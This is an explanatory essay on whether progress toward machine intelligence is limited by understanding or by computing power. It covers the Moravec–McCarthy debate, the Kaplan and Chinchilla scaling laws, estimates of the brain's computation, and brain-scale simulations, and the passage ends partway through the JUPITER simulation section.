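# Is progress toward machine intelligence limited by understanding or by computing power?

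## What does it mean to say that understanding, and not computing power, is the limit?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make machines do what people do by thinking. It requires at least a fast enough computer and someone who knows what program to run on it. Since the 1970s, researchers have disagreed about which of these limits progress. Some think that computers are too weak, and that workable programs will follow once they are powerful enough. Others think that nobody knows what program to write, and that faster computers won't fix that. A third group points to data, meaning the text, images or experience from which a modern system learns. The answer affects any forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks, because growth in computing power is easier to predict than the arrival of new ideas.

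### The dispute of 1976

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, argued that his colleagues were working with about a millionth of the computing power they needed. He based part of his estimate on eyesight. He assumed that the visual system applies about a thousand simple operations in succession to an image of a million points, and that the eye handles about ten images a second, which makes 10,000 whole-image operations a second. A PDP-10, a standard laboratory computer of the time, needed 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was too slow by a factor of 1.6 million. He reduced this figure by a factor of about ten to allow for shortcuts. He thought that electronics could close the gap within a decade.

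He compared the problem to flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible, but early builders with weak engines struggled badly, and people worked out the finer points of aerodynamics after they had some experience with bad aeroplanes. "With enough power anything will fly," he wrote. He had little patience with colleagues who wanted AI to resemble theoretical physics, where researchers would find the laws of intelligence and building the machine would then be trivial.

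John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who named the field, answered seventeen days later in a set of notes, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He saw "no guarantee that the current ideas in artificial intelligence are adequate", even with a billion times the processing power then available, a thousand times what Moravec had asked for. He also thought that existing computers, programmed well enough, could reach human-level intelligence. But he was closer to Moravec on what to do next than on what was missing, since he granted that the shortest path might well include Moravec's million-fold increase in computing power.

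Moravec had claimed that brute-force solutions to most AI problems already existed and were merely too slow to run. McCarthy called this false. His strongest argument was that, by Moravec's own figures, a PDP-10 could completely process one picture in 160,000 seconds, a little under two days, and Moravec had already used several times that much machine time. If speed were the only obstacle, Moravec could have run the program over a weekend and shown the result.

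I think McCarthy wins that exchange, as far as it goes.

A slow machine with the right program still gets the right answer eventually, and nobody had such a program. But the test does not refute Moravec's other claim, that computing power helps people find the program. A researcher who waits two days for each picture cannot compare many schemes. In a later essay, *ripples and puddles*, Moravec allowed that missing concepts might plausibly be the obstacle for reasoning, but he called the idea "preposterous for sensing" because eyes and ears deliver megabytes of raw data every second.

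McCarthy (2007), in *WHAT IS ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE?*, still held that the computers of thirty years earlier were "fast enough if only we knew how to program them". He added that whenever a computer needs a great deal of calculation to do as well as a person, its designers do not understand the mechanisms that would do the task efficiently. This criterion makes his position hard to refute, because even a machine that matched people by enormous calculation would count as further proof that understanding was missing. His position therefore contains two claims: that ideas limit whether machines can reach human-level intelligence at all, and that ideas limit how efficiently they can do so. The second could be true even if the first is false.

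The dispute continues in much the same form. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, published by the news outlet Transformer, reports that there is little hard evidence that larger models will stop improving. It also reports that prominent researchers such as Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, expect that making models larger will not be enough to reach human-level AI.

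### How a network learns

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a system, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations, such as one multiplication). Today's leading systems use neural networks, which are layers of simple units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is an adjustable number called a parameter or weight. In training, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report*, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, over a very large number of examples. These examples are the data, which a language model receives as tokens (words or pieces of words). The architecture, which people choose before training, consists of the parts of the network, how they connect, and what each one calculates.

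A 200-line program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy shows the whole process on a very small scale. It trains a miniature language model on a list of 32,000 names, and The Daily Compress' *microgpt* (2026) lists its parts. The model has 4,192 parameters and handles one character at a time, using 27 symbols (26 letters and a marker for the edge of a name). Suppose the name is "emma". After "em", the network outputs a probability for each of the 27 symbols, and the right answer is "m". The error, called the loss, is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to "m". The loss is close to zero when p is close to 1, and large when p is small. The program works out whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss, shifts each one a little in the direction that lowers it, and goes on to the next name. Over 1,000 names the loss falls from about 3.3, the value for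 random guessing among 27 symbols, to about 2.37, which corresponds to guessing among eleven.

In *microgpt*, Karpathy describes this file as the full algorithmic content of such a model and adds that "everything else is just efficiency." But that efficiency matters. Training the toy model takes about 180 million FLOP if names average seven symbols. Training Gopher, a large language model that DeepMind built in 2021, took 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, about three million billion times as much.

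### Three kinds of understanding

People who say that understanding is the limit may mean any of three kinds of knowledge. The first is knowledge of how the brain works. The second, architectural understanding, is knowledge of which architecture and learning rule would produce general intelligence, whether people copy them from biology or find them by trial. The third is knowledge of why a design works, a theory good enough that an engineer could have predicted the result without building the design.

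McCarthy wanted an account of the mechanisms of intelligence, which is close to knowing why a design works, but he did not insist that the design copy the brain. In 1976 he rejected the argument that neural networks must be the right approach because animals have them, since evolution can reach only some of the possible designs. Moravec expected engineers to find out which design works by building things, and to get the theory afterwards.

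On that narrower point of method, the transformer supports Moravec. The transformer is the network architecture, introduced in 2017, behind most of today's leading models. Its attention mechanism lets the network weigh the parts of a text by their relevance to one another. Much of what researchers know about it comes from measurement. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers of many shapes and sizes and found that shape hardly mattered once the number of parameters was fixed. A network of 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a network with 48 narrower ones. They remarked that this would follow if deep transformers behave like collections of shallower ones, as other researchers had suggested about a different kind of network, but they did not pursue the idea. They also warned that some of the constants in their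 formulas depend on how text is cut into tokens and have no fundamental meaning.

So engineers could choose a shape with confidence but could not explain why the choice was safe. Theorists have since proposed explanations, some starting from the measured curves. Engineers can therefore know which design works for a task before anyone knows why, and our failure to understand these systems does not by itself mean that anything is holding them back. This does not establish that the transformer is a design for *general* intelligence.

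### What counts as a limit

A limiting factor, in the sense used from here on, is the input whose increase would raise progress most at the margin. To make that exact, hold every other input where it is, raise one of them by a small fixed percentage, and see how much progress rises; the limiting factor is the input with the largest rise. The same percentage matters because nobody can compare one more idea with one more FLOP directly. (One could compare a dollar spent on each instead, and might get a different answer.)

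An input can be necessary without being the limit, as oxygen is for a runner at sea level. Researchers have tried to measure how much each input contributed to past progress, but the largest contributor is not necessarily the limit. The limit can also change from year to year.

How understanding and compute combine matters a great deal. Suppose each has a score. Output might be the product of the two scores, or the lower score might cap it, in which case any surplus of the other input is wasted.

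| Understanding | Compute | Output if the inputs multiply | Output if the scarcest input sets the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 2 |
| 2 | 16 | 32 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 32 | 4 |
| 16 | 8 | 128 | 8 |

If the inputs multiply, doubling either one doubles the output, so it makes sense to buy whichever is cheaper. If there is a ceiling, doubling compute from 8 to 16 does not increase the output, while doubling understanding doubles it. In the last row, understanding exceeds compute, so compute is the limit.

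McCarthy's remark about a billion times the processing power only makes sense if understanding sets a ceiling on progress, or if progress is the product of understanding and computing power and understanding is zero. Moravec's view doesn't fit neatly into either the ceiling model or the multiplication model, because he expected more computing power to improve understanding by allowing more experiments, which would lead to better designs. Real cases probably lie somewhere between the two models, and economists have a formula for how easily one input substitutes for another that can describe where.

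### A formula for size and data

For two inputs, the size of a model and the amount of its training data, researchers have a measured version of such a table. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 transformers at DeepMind and fitted their losses with a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

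L is the loss at the end of training, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that an ideal predictor would still have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's finite size. It shrinks as N grows, and the exponent a sets how fast. B/D^b is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text. The five constants E, A, B, a and b come from fitting the curve to experiments.

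The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published were inaccurate. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a chart and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early and that rounding had added to the error. Their corrected fit has E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. The table below applies it to Gopher and to Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained with about the same compute as Gopher to test their conclusions.

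| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Unavoidable loss (E) | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Loss from finite size (A/N^a) | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Loss from finite data (B/D^b) | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss (L) | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| Saving from doubling N | 0.011 | 0.017 |
| Saving from doubling D | 0.030 | 0.017 |

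Gopher's limiting factor was data. Doubling its training text would have reduced its loss almost three times as much as doubling its size, and either would have doubled the training compute. For Chinchilla, the two reductions are equal, which means its compute was well divided between model size and data. Gopher's loss was 2.00 and Chinchilla's was 1.97, a larger improvement than it appears because most of each figure is loss that no model can remove. Chinchilla cut the removable part by about a seventh, and it beat Gopher by more than seven percentage points on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge.

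The formula describes a case between the two worlds in the earlier table. Enlarging Gopher would always lower its loss a little, but even a model of unlimited size trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would still have a loss of 1.95.

Better understanding would change the formula's constants. A better architecture or learning rule would lower A or B, or raise an exponent, so the same N and D would give a lower loss. Someone who holds that compute is the limit expects most of the remaining gains to come from raising N and D along the present curve, while someone who holds that understanding is the limit expects them to come from a different curve. The formula cannot refute a sceptic who doubts that lower loss will lead to machine intelligence, because L measures error in predicting text and no term gives the loss at which a system would match people across most intellectual tasks, if there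 is one.

### Two rules for dividing compute

Training a transformer takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. With a fixed amount of compute, developers can train a larger model only on less text, so they have to choose how large to make the model and how much text to use.

Kaplan and colleagues published the first influential rule in 2020. They found that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73 and the amount of data only as compute to the power 0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this rule. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, Gopher 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG 530 billion, and all three were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

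Hoffmann and colleagues overturned the rule two years later. In one of their methods, they fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes on each, and looked for the size with the lowest loss. Each budget had a clear best size, and as the budget increased, the best model size and the amount of training data grew at about the same rate. Ten times the compute should therefore go into a model about 3.2 times larger, trained on about 3.2 times as much text. For Gopher's compute budget, this meant training Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, on more than four times as many tokens.

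The rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter follows from the formula. When a compute budget is divided optimally between model size and data, a 1% increase in size lowers loss by as much as the matching 1% cut in data raises it, so a × A/N^a must equal b × B/D^b. If a and b are equal, this reduces to (D/N)^a = B/A, and the best ratio of tokens to parameters is the same at every budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives this derivation and shows that, with exponents of about 0.35, a ratio of 20 requires B to be about 2.85 times A.

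Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan's team to two causes. Kaplan's team had used the same training schedule for every run, which made short runs look worse than they needed to, and most of its models were small. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) traces most of the gap to how Kaplan's team counted parameters. The team left out the embedding parameters, the table that turns each token into numbers, which make up a large share of a tiny model. Simulated models that follow the Chinchilla law, when counted in Kaplan's way and kept to Kaplan's sizes, give an exponent close to the 0.73 that Kaplan's team reported. The 2020 rule described small models fairly well, but the industry applied it to models a hundred times larger.

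This failure is instructive for anyone trying to separate compute from understanding. For two years developers had the machines and the architecture but used their compute badly because they lacked a piece of knowledge about how to use it. That knowledge was not deep, but it took more than 400 training runs to get.

The newer rule has held up better, though its constants are still unsettled. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) refits 217 of the original runs and gets a data exponent of 0.46 or 0.44, depending on how it scores the errors, compared with 0.37 in the worked example. Kaplan's formula is worse at extrapolating to token-to-parameter ratios that were absent from the fit: *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports that it explains about half of the variation in such cases (an R² of 0.50), compared with 0.78 for Chinchilla's.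 But part of Kaplan's approach may still be useful. In his formula, a larger model helps less when text is scarce, while in Chinchilla's the benefit doesn't depend on the amount of text. *Skaling* (2026) combines this dependence with Chinchilla's exponents and predicts the losses of held-out models more accurately in most of its tests.

Developers today often train small models on far more text than the recommended 20 tokens per parameter because small models are cheaper to run for users, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Bengio and colleagues add that recent gains have come increasingly from refinement after the initial training and from extra compute at the time of use, and neither appears in a formula with only N and D.

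## Do computers already match the brain in raw computation?

Moravec and McCarthy disagreed about whether computers were fast enough, and neither had a firm figure for the speed required. Researchers have since published many estimates of the FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second) that a digital computer would need to do what a brain does. They aren't direct measurements of the brain, because a brain doesn't do arithmetic. The estimates range over many powers of ten, and much of the spread comes from differences in what people mean by "do what a brain does".

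### Scaling up from the eye

In the mid-1980s Moravec redid his estimate, starting from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers already had programs that did part of its job. The retina is connected to the brain by the million fibres of the optic nerve, each of which signals an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. A robot-vision program needs about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement. A million detections, ten times a second, therefore take a billion (10^9) instructions a second, as Moravec (1998) calculates in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, an excerpt from his book *Robot*.

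In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that for his 1988 book, *Mind Children*, he scaled his estimate for the retina up to the whole brain by the number of neurons (nerve cells) and arrived at 10^13 operations a second. Ten years later he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times the size of the retina, which gives 10^14. The earlier figure is a little puzzling, because in *Robot* he counts 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, a ratio of 1,000, which would have given only 10^12.

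A bigger doubt is whether the retina does as little as Moravec assumed. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy that reviews Moravec's method and its rivals. His summary for general readers, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), points out that the retina also anticipates motion, signals when an expected stimulus fails to appear, and adapts to changes in light. Neural networks that predict the output of its cells would need roughly 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina alone, 10,000 to 100,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling up from the retina gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith puts little weight on this result because the networks may do far more arithmetic than the task requires.

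Moravec was estimating the computing power needed for efficient programs that would reproduce what a group of a thousand or so neurons achieves together, not for a simulation of each neuron. His later figure amounts to 1,000 instructions a second per neuron, which he thought was probably too few to simulate one.

### Counting spikes

The more common method starts from the brain's parts. A neuron signals other neurons by firing brief electrical pulses, called spikes, and the signals pass through junctions called synapses. The method multiplies the number of synapses by how often a spike reaches each one, then by the arithmetic needed to represent each spike's arrival, which gives a rate in FLOP/s.

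The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil made a well-known estimate of this kind in 1999. He assumed 10^14 connections, each performing 200 calculations a second, for a total of 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. In 2005 he added an upper figure of 10^19 for simulating a particular person's brain, allowing a thousand calculations for every event at a synapse.

If he meant the 200 as a firing rate, it is far too high. Carlsmith cites a 2003 analysis by the neuroscientist Peter Lennie, who calculated that an average of 1.8 spikes per neuron per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. Some neurons fire more than a hundred times a second, but most are quiet most of the time. Averages from recordings are probably too high, because electrodes tend to pick up the active cells. Carlsmith settles on an average of 0.1 to 1 spike per second.

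The table below shows his estimate for the synapses. The low and high columns contain his figures, and the middle column gives the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 | 3 × 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Spikes reaching each synapse per second | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| FLOP per spike at a synapse | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10^13 | about 10^15 | 10^17 |

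The low figure of 1 FLOP per spike represents a single addition, in which an arriving spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a fixed amount equal to the strength of that synapse. In reality the effect builds and fades over about 20 milliseconds. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar estimated that calculating this takes 40 FLOP, and Carlsmith's figure of 100 is more than enough to cover it.

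A model must also calculate when each neuron fires. This can take a lot of computation, even though there are at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, because the model may have to check every neuron a thousand times a second, whether or not a spike has arrived. Carlsmith allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, which for 10^11 neurons is again 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He thinks that learning fits into the same range, and that the brain's slower chemical signals probably wouldn't add much.

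He concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to perform the brain's tasks, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed below 10%. One basis for the higher figure is a deep neural network that one team used to imitate a single detailed model neuron. Using such a network for every neuron in the brain would take around 10^21 FLOP/s.

Vision offers a cross-check. An image-recognition network used about 10^9 FLOP per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so running the network at that rate would take 10^10 FLOP/s. In his middle case, Carlsmith assumes that this task uses between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain's capacity and that matching human performance would take 100 times as much computation as the network uses. This implies 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. That is close to the earlier estimate, but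 he calls the percentages "very made-up", and other guesses give answers from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

All these figures estimate how much computation would be enough to match the brain. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge you know is an old one. Counting its bricks gives you a number that would be enough, but not the minimum. Evolution couldn't redesign the brain from scratch and had to keep it small and limit its energy use, so a better design might need less computation. Carlsmith finds the arguments that his range is too high more persuasive than the arguments that it is too low.

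### Why a simulation costs ten thousand times more

In *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate that a human-scale brain simulation would need about 10^19 FLOP/s and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory (a petabyte is 10^15 bytes). That processing speed is ten thousand times Carlsmith's central figure.

The gap exists largely because the estimates are for different tasks. Carlsmith estimates the computation needed to perform any mental task a person can, by any method. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate what it takes to run a model of the brain itself, synapse by synapse, which is usually done wastefully. Their longer *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* explains that such programs typically update every neuron and synapse every 0.1 milliseconds, even where nothing has happened. A synapse that receives about one spike a second is therefore updated 10,000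 times a second.

This can account for nearly all of the gap. Replacing 0.3 spikes a second with 10,000 updates a second in the middle column of the table raises the total from about 10^15 to 3 × 10^19, within a factor of about three of the published figure. This is a rough reconstruction of a more detailed calculation. The neurons add much less to the total. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the flow of ions through a cell's membrane, takes about a million FLOP/s. Dividing each of 10^11 neurons into five sections and running the model on every section would take 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about a sixtieth of the figure for the synapses.

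Programmers can avoid much of this work with an event-driven simulation, which updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this would cut the compute needed to simulate a whole brain by a few orders of magnitude (factors of ten). But most software for AI chips doesn't yet support this method, and the reduction is smaller when many neurons fire at once.

Memory use is harder to reduce, because the program has to store the state of every synapse, including idle ones. A petabyte holds 2.5 × 10^14 four-byte numbers, which is only two or three for each of 10^14 synapses.

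A computer running at 10 EFLOP/s would not necessarily produce a working mind either. The two reference models in the full report leave out lasting changes in the synapses, so a brain simulated with either model could not form new memories. Both also omit the chemicals that adjust the activity of whole groups of neurons. Nobody knows how much of this detail matters. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a 2008 roadmap whose estimates ranged from 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s, depending on the level of detail.

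### What the machines can do

The H100 is a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, though no longer its newest. Elon Musk's company xAI built a cluster of 100,000 H100s called Colossus. Zanichelli and colleagues put its theoretical peak at over 100 EFLOP/s, or about 10^15 FLOP/s per chip. They also give figures for El Capitan, a US government supercomputer. The table uses the H100's standard memory of 80 gigabytes.

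| Machine | Peak FLOP/s | Memory | Multiple of Carlsmith's 10^15 | Multiple of the 10^19 for a simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | 10^15 | 80 gigabytes | 1 | 0.0001 |
| El Capitan | 1.74 × 10^18 | 5.4 petabytes | 1,740 | 0.17 |
| 100,000 H100s | 10^20 | 8 petabytes | 100,000 | 10 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because El Capitan's figure is for 64-bit arithmetic and the H100's is for 16-bit, which is much less demanding. The lower precision is probably suitable for a comparison with the brain, since Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits would be adequate for a synapse.

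So one chip matches Carlsmith's central estimate, and a large cluster exceeds what a brain simulation would require. By most of the estimates above, computers already match the brain in raw computation.

The chip that matches the brain's arithmetic has far less memory than the brain. In 1998 Moravec allowed one byte for each of 10^14 synapses, or 100 terabytes. Holding that much would take 1,250 H100s, so a single H100 has less than a thousandth of the storage. Carlsmith assumes that memory and communication are adequate, and he says his figures can't show which actual computers could do what the brain does.

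Moravec expected memory to keep pace with processing speed. He wrote that machines had carried about one byte of memory for each instruction per second throughout the history of computing, and he estimated that the brain did too. Computers have since fallen far below that ratio. El Capitan has about one byte for every 320 operations per second, and an H100 has one for every 12,500. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak processing speed has grown about threefold every two years, while the rate at which chips can read memory has grown only 1.6-fold and the rate at which they can exchange data only 1.4-fold. Moving data is now the main constraint on large brain simulations.

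### A lifetime of computation

Having the hardware to run a system is not enough to create it. Training, for which the nearest human equivalent is growing up, means running the system again and again. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that needed about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture and a billion times as much to train.

A brain that does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s performs 10^24 FLOP in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the compute used in AI, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP and training xAI's Grok 4 (2025) took about 5 × 10^26. No comparable estimate seems to be public for the leading closed models of 2026. The next table converts these training estimates into human lifetimes, with Gopher for comparison.

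| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Lifetimes if the brain does 10^13 FLOP/s | Lifetimes at 10^15 | Lifetimes at 10^17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 5.76 × 10^23 | 58 | 0.6 | 0.006 |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | 2,000 | 20 | 0.2 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 50,000 | 500 | 5 |

Training Grok 4 took more computation than a human brain performs in a lifetime, even at the top of Carlsmith's range of estimates for the brain. Training GPT-4 also took more than a lifetime's worth at his central estimate, but only about six years' worth at the top of the range.

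Two systems that use the same total computation can also differ greatly in size. The language model Gopher had 280 billion parameters, and the brain has at least 10^14 synapses. If one synapse counts for roughly one parameter, which is a loose comparison, the brain is more than 350 times larger. Developers have used their compute to train relatively small networks on a great deal of text.

### Does that leave only the design?

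Even if a person learns to think with 10^24 FLOP, and developers have spent hundreds of times that without producing a machine that matches people across most intellectual tasks, it may not follow that only the right design is missing. McCarthy took a similar view when the evidence for it was much weaker. Moravec recalls him joking that the missing breakthroughs amounted to "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". The computers McCarthy thought fast enough ran at about a million operations a second, a billionth of the speed of an H100.

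The argument is partly right. If Carlsmith's central figure is right, training GPT-4 took twenty times as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime, yet GPT-4 plainly did not match people across most intellectual tasks. A brain's worth of computation is therefore not enough by itself.

An earlier case provides weaker evidence. By 2004 several supercomputers had passed Moravec's 1988 estimate for the brain of 10^13 operations a second. One of them, at Virginia Tech, was built from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars. No thinking machine followed, but hardly anyone was using supercomputers to look for one. Moravec had predicted this in 1998, when he asked why anybody would tie up a $20 million machine to imitate one human being. Finding a design by experiment depends on how much computing power researchers can afford to use, so the fastest machine in the world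 may not help them.

It doesn't follow that *only* the design is missing, because the lifetime sum leaves out the computation it took to find the brain's design. A newborn's brain starts with an architecture and a way of learning, and evolution found both by trying variations on enormous numbers of animals over hundreds of millions of years. Leaving this out is like counting the compute for Chinchilla's final training run but not for the more than 400 experimental models its makers used to work out how to divide their compute budget.

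Moravec notes that the human genome holds only a few billion bits, far too few to specify 10^14 synapses one by one, so most of what an adult brain contains must come from experience. Evolution may still have contributed a lot, because even a short design can take a lot of computation to find. The Chinchilla scaling rule, for example, fits on one line, but finding it required training many language models.

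Based on the lifetime sum and Carlsmith's central estimate, today's large clusters could probably train the brain's design if researchers already had it in a form that computers could run efficiently. We can't infer from this whether more compute would help researchers find such a design. Carlsmith treats the two questions separately, and his estimates deliberately leave out what training or engineering could actually produce.

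Eliezer Yudkowsky goes further in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), denying that the brain's computing power is a special threshold. He argues that how much compute a machine intelligence needs depends on how much its builders know, and that almost nobody knows how one varies with the other. He is confident that builders who really understood intelligence could manage with less compute than the brain uses. One of his reasons is that neurons are slow, with even a fast one firing only about 200 times a second. Anything the brain does in a moment can therefore involve no more than about 100 steps in sequence, and the brain compensates by doing huge numbers of things at once. A chip can carry out a billion steps in sequence. It can imitate a parallel machine by doing the work one piece at a time, but a parallel machine cannot in general speed up work in which each step depends on the last.

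I find this persuasive about the minimum compute needed, but builders with less design knowledge than evolution built into the brain may need far more than a brain's worth, and we can't tell how much more from the lifetime total. Passing the brain's figure therefore tells us very little about whether understanding or computing power is the limit.

Brain modelling is the clearest case of hardware getting ahead of knowledge. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) identifies a shortage of good experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms, as the main barrier to better models. A computer cluster can store a number for every synapse in a human brain, but nobody has measured the values.

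## What have simulations as large as a brain done?

Researchers have several times simulated networks with about as many neurons as a human brain. The networks have produced rhythms like those of living brains, but nobody seems to have reported one solving a problem. These simulations are the closest thing to a direct test of whether size is enough for intelligence, although most of the researchers had other aims.

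### From 27 processors to 11 million cores

On 27 October 2005 Eugene Izhikevich, a researcher at the Neurosciences Institute, finished simulating a network of 10^11 neurons and almost 10^15 synapses. It represented a sheet of cortex (the brain's folded outer layer) 30 centimetres on each side, together with the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex. His 27 processors took 50 days to calculate one second of activity. In that second he saw alpha and gamma rhythms, regular oscillations that electrodes also pick up from living brains, and clusters of neurons that switched between active and quiet states. The wiring followed the layered anatomy of the cortex, but according to acamedia.info the brain-size version left out plasticity, the changes in synapse strength through which brains learn. One use of the simulation, according to the same site, was as a benchmark for the computing resources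 that a model of this size needs.

Four years later a team at IBM led by Dharmendra Modha simulated 1.6 billion neurons and nearly 9 trillion synapses, more than a cat's cortex contains and about 4.5% of the human cortex. They used point neurons, which represent each nerve cell with a few equations and leave out its branches and internal chemistry. *The Cat is Out of the Bag* (Ananthanarayanan, Esser and colleagues, 2009) reports that the network filled essentially all of the computer's 144 terabytes of memory. Much of the wiring followed statistics from a study of cat cortex. When the team stimulated the network, activity spread through it much as it does in real brains, and in other runs the network alternated between active and quiet periods, as a brain does in sleep. The model was 200 times larger than the one the team had run three years earlier, but Modha (2009) wrote that the rat-scale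 version "does not sniff cheese", and that neuroscience could not yet explain how to wire up a system that thinks.

Japan's K computer set the next record in 2013, simulating 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses (Medical Xpress, 2013). It took 40 minutes to simulate one second of brain activity (Gizmodo, *This computer took 40 minutes to simulate one second of brain activity*). According to Dice Insights (2013), the researchers connected the neurons at random. They wanted to know how well a supercomputer could handle such a network and did not expect to discover anything about the brain.

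In 2025 a Japanese and American team simulated a mouse cortex of about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses on Fugaku, the K computer's successor. They chose to model each neuron more faithfully rather than simulate more neurons. They built the model's 86 regions from the Allen Institute's databases of mouse cell types and connections, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* (2025). Anton Arkhipov, who worked on the project, called the run a technical milestone and said it gave the team confidence that much larger models were achievable.

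*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest recent run, a network of 86 billion point neurons and 100 trillion synapses on the Chinese supercomputer LineShine. LineShine took first place in the world ranking in June, according to Maruccia (2026) in *China just built the world's most powerful supercomputer*. Feng, Lyu and colleagues used brain scans to decide how many neurons each region should have and how densely the regions should connect, and set the rest at random. The results they show are the firing of 5,638 neurons, about one in 15 million, in a normal condition and in one meant to resemble epilepsy.

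| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Reported speed | Source of the wiring | Observed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 10^11 | almost 10^15 | 1 second in 50 days | General anatomy of mammalian cortex and thalamus | Alpha and gamma rhythms, active and quiet states |
| IBM, 2009 | 1.6 billion | nearly 9 trillion | 83 to 1,000 times slower than a brain | Statistics from cat cortex | Spreading waves, active and quiet periods |
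| K computer, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | 1 second in 40 minutes | Random | A test of the computer |
| Fugaku, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | 7.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s | Databases of mouse cells and connections | A demonstration that the model runs |
| LineShine, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s | Brain scans between regions, chance within them | Normal and epilepsy-like firing |

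LineShine's speed is about 1% of the theoretical maximum for the processors in use, because much of the work is fetching scattered connections from memory.

Forecasts about the hardware were fairly accurate. Modha predicted in 2009 that a human-scale simulation at close to real speed might be possible in 2019. A group at Fudan University in Shanghai published a run with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses in 2024, and LineShine doubled the number of synapses two years later. Simulations therefore reached the predicted size five to seven years late.

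### The JUPITER claim

JUPITER is a German supercomputer that performs about 10^18 operations a second. In December 2025, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues wrote in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* that their method could reach 2 × 10^10 neurons and 10^14 synapses on JUPITER, roughly the size of the human cortex. Tangermann, in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, wrote that the team had already demonstrated this.

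The largest network they simulated had 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses, which is 1.2% of the neurons and 2.6% of the synapses in the projected network. Their scaling test used up to 1,024 GPUs (graphics processors, chips also used to train AI systems) on Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer. Each GPU held 225,000 neurons and 2.53 billion synapses. Every neuron had 11,250 incoming connections from neurons that the program picked at random.

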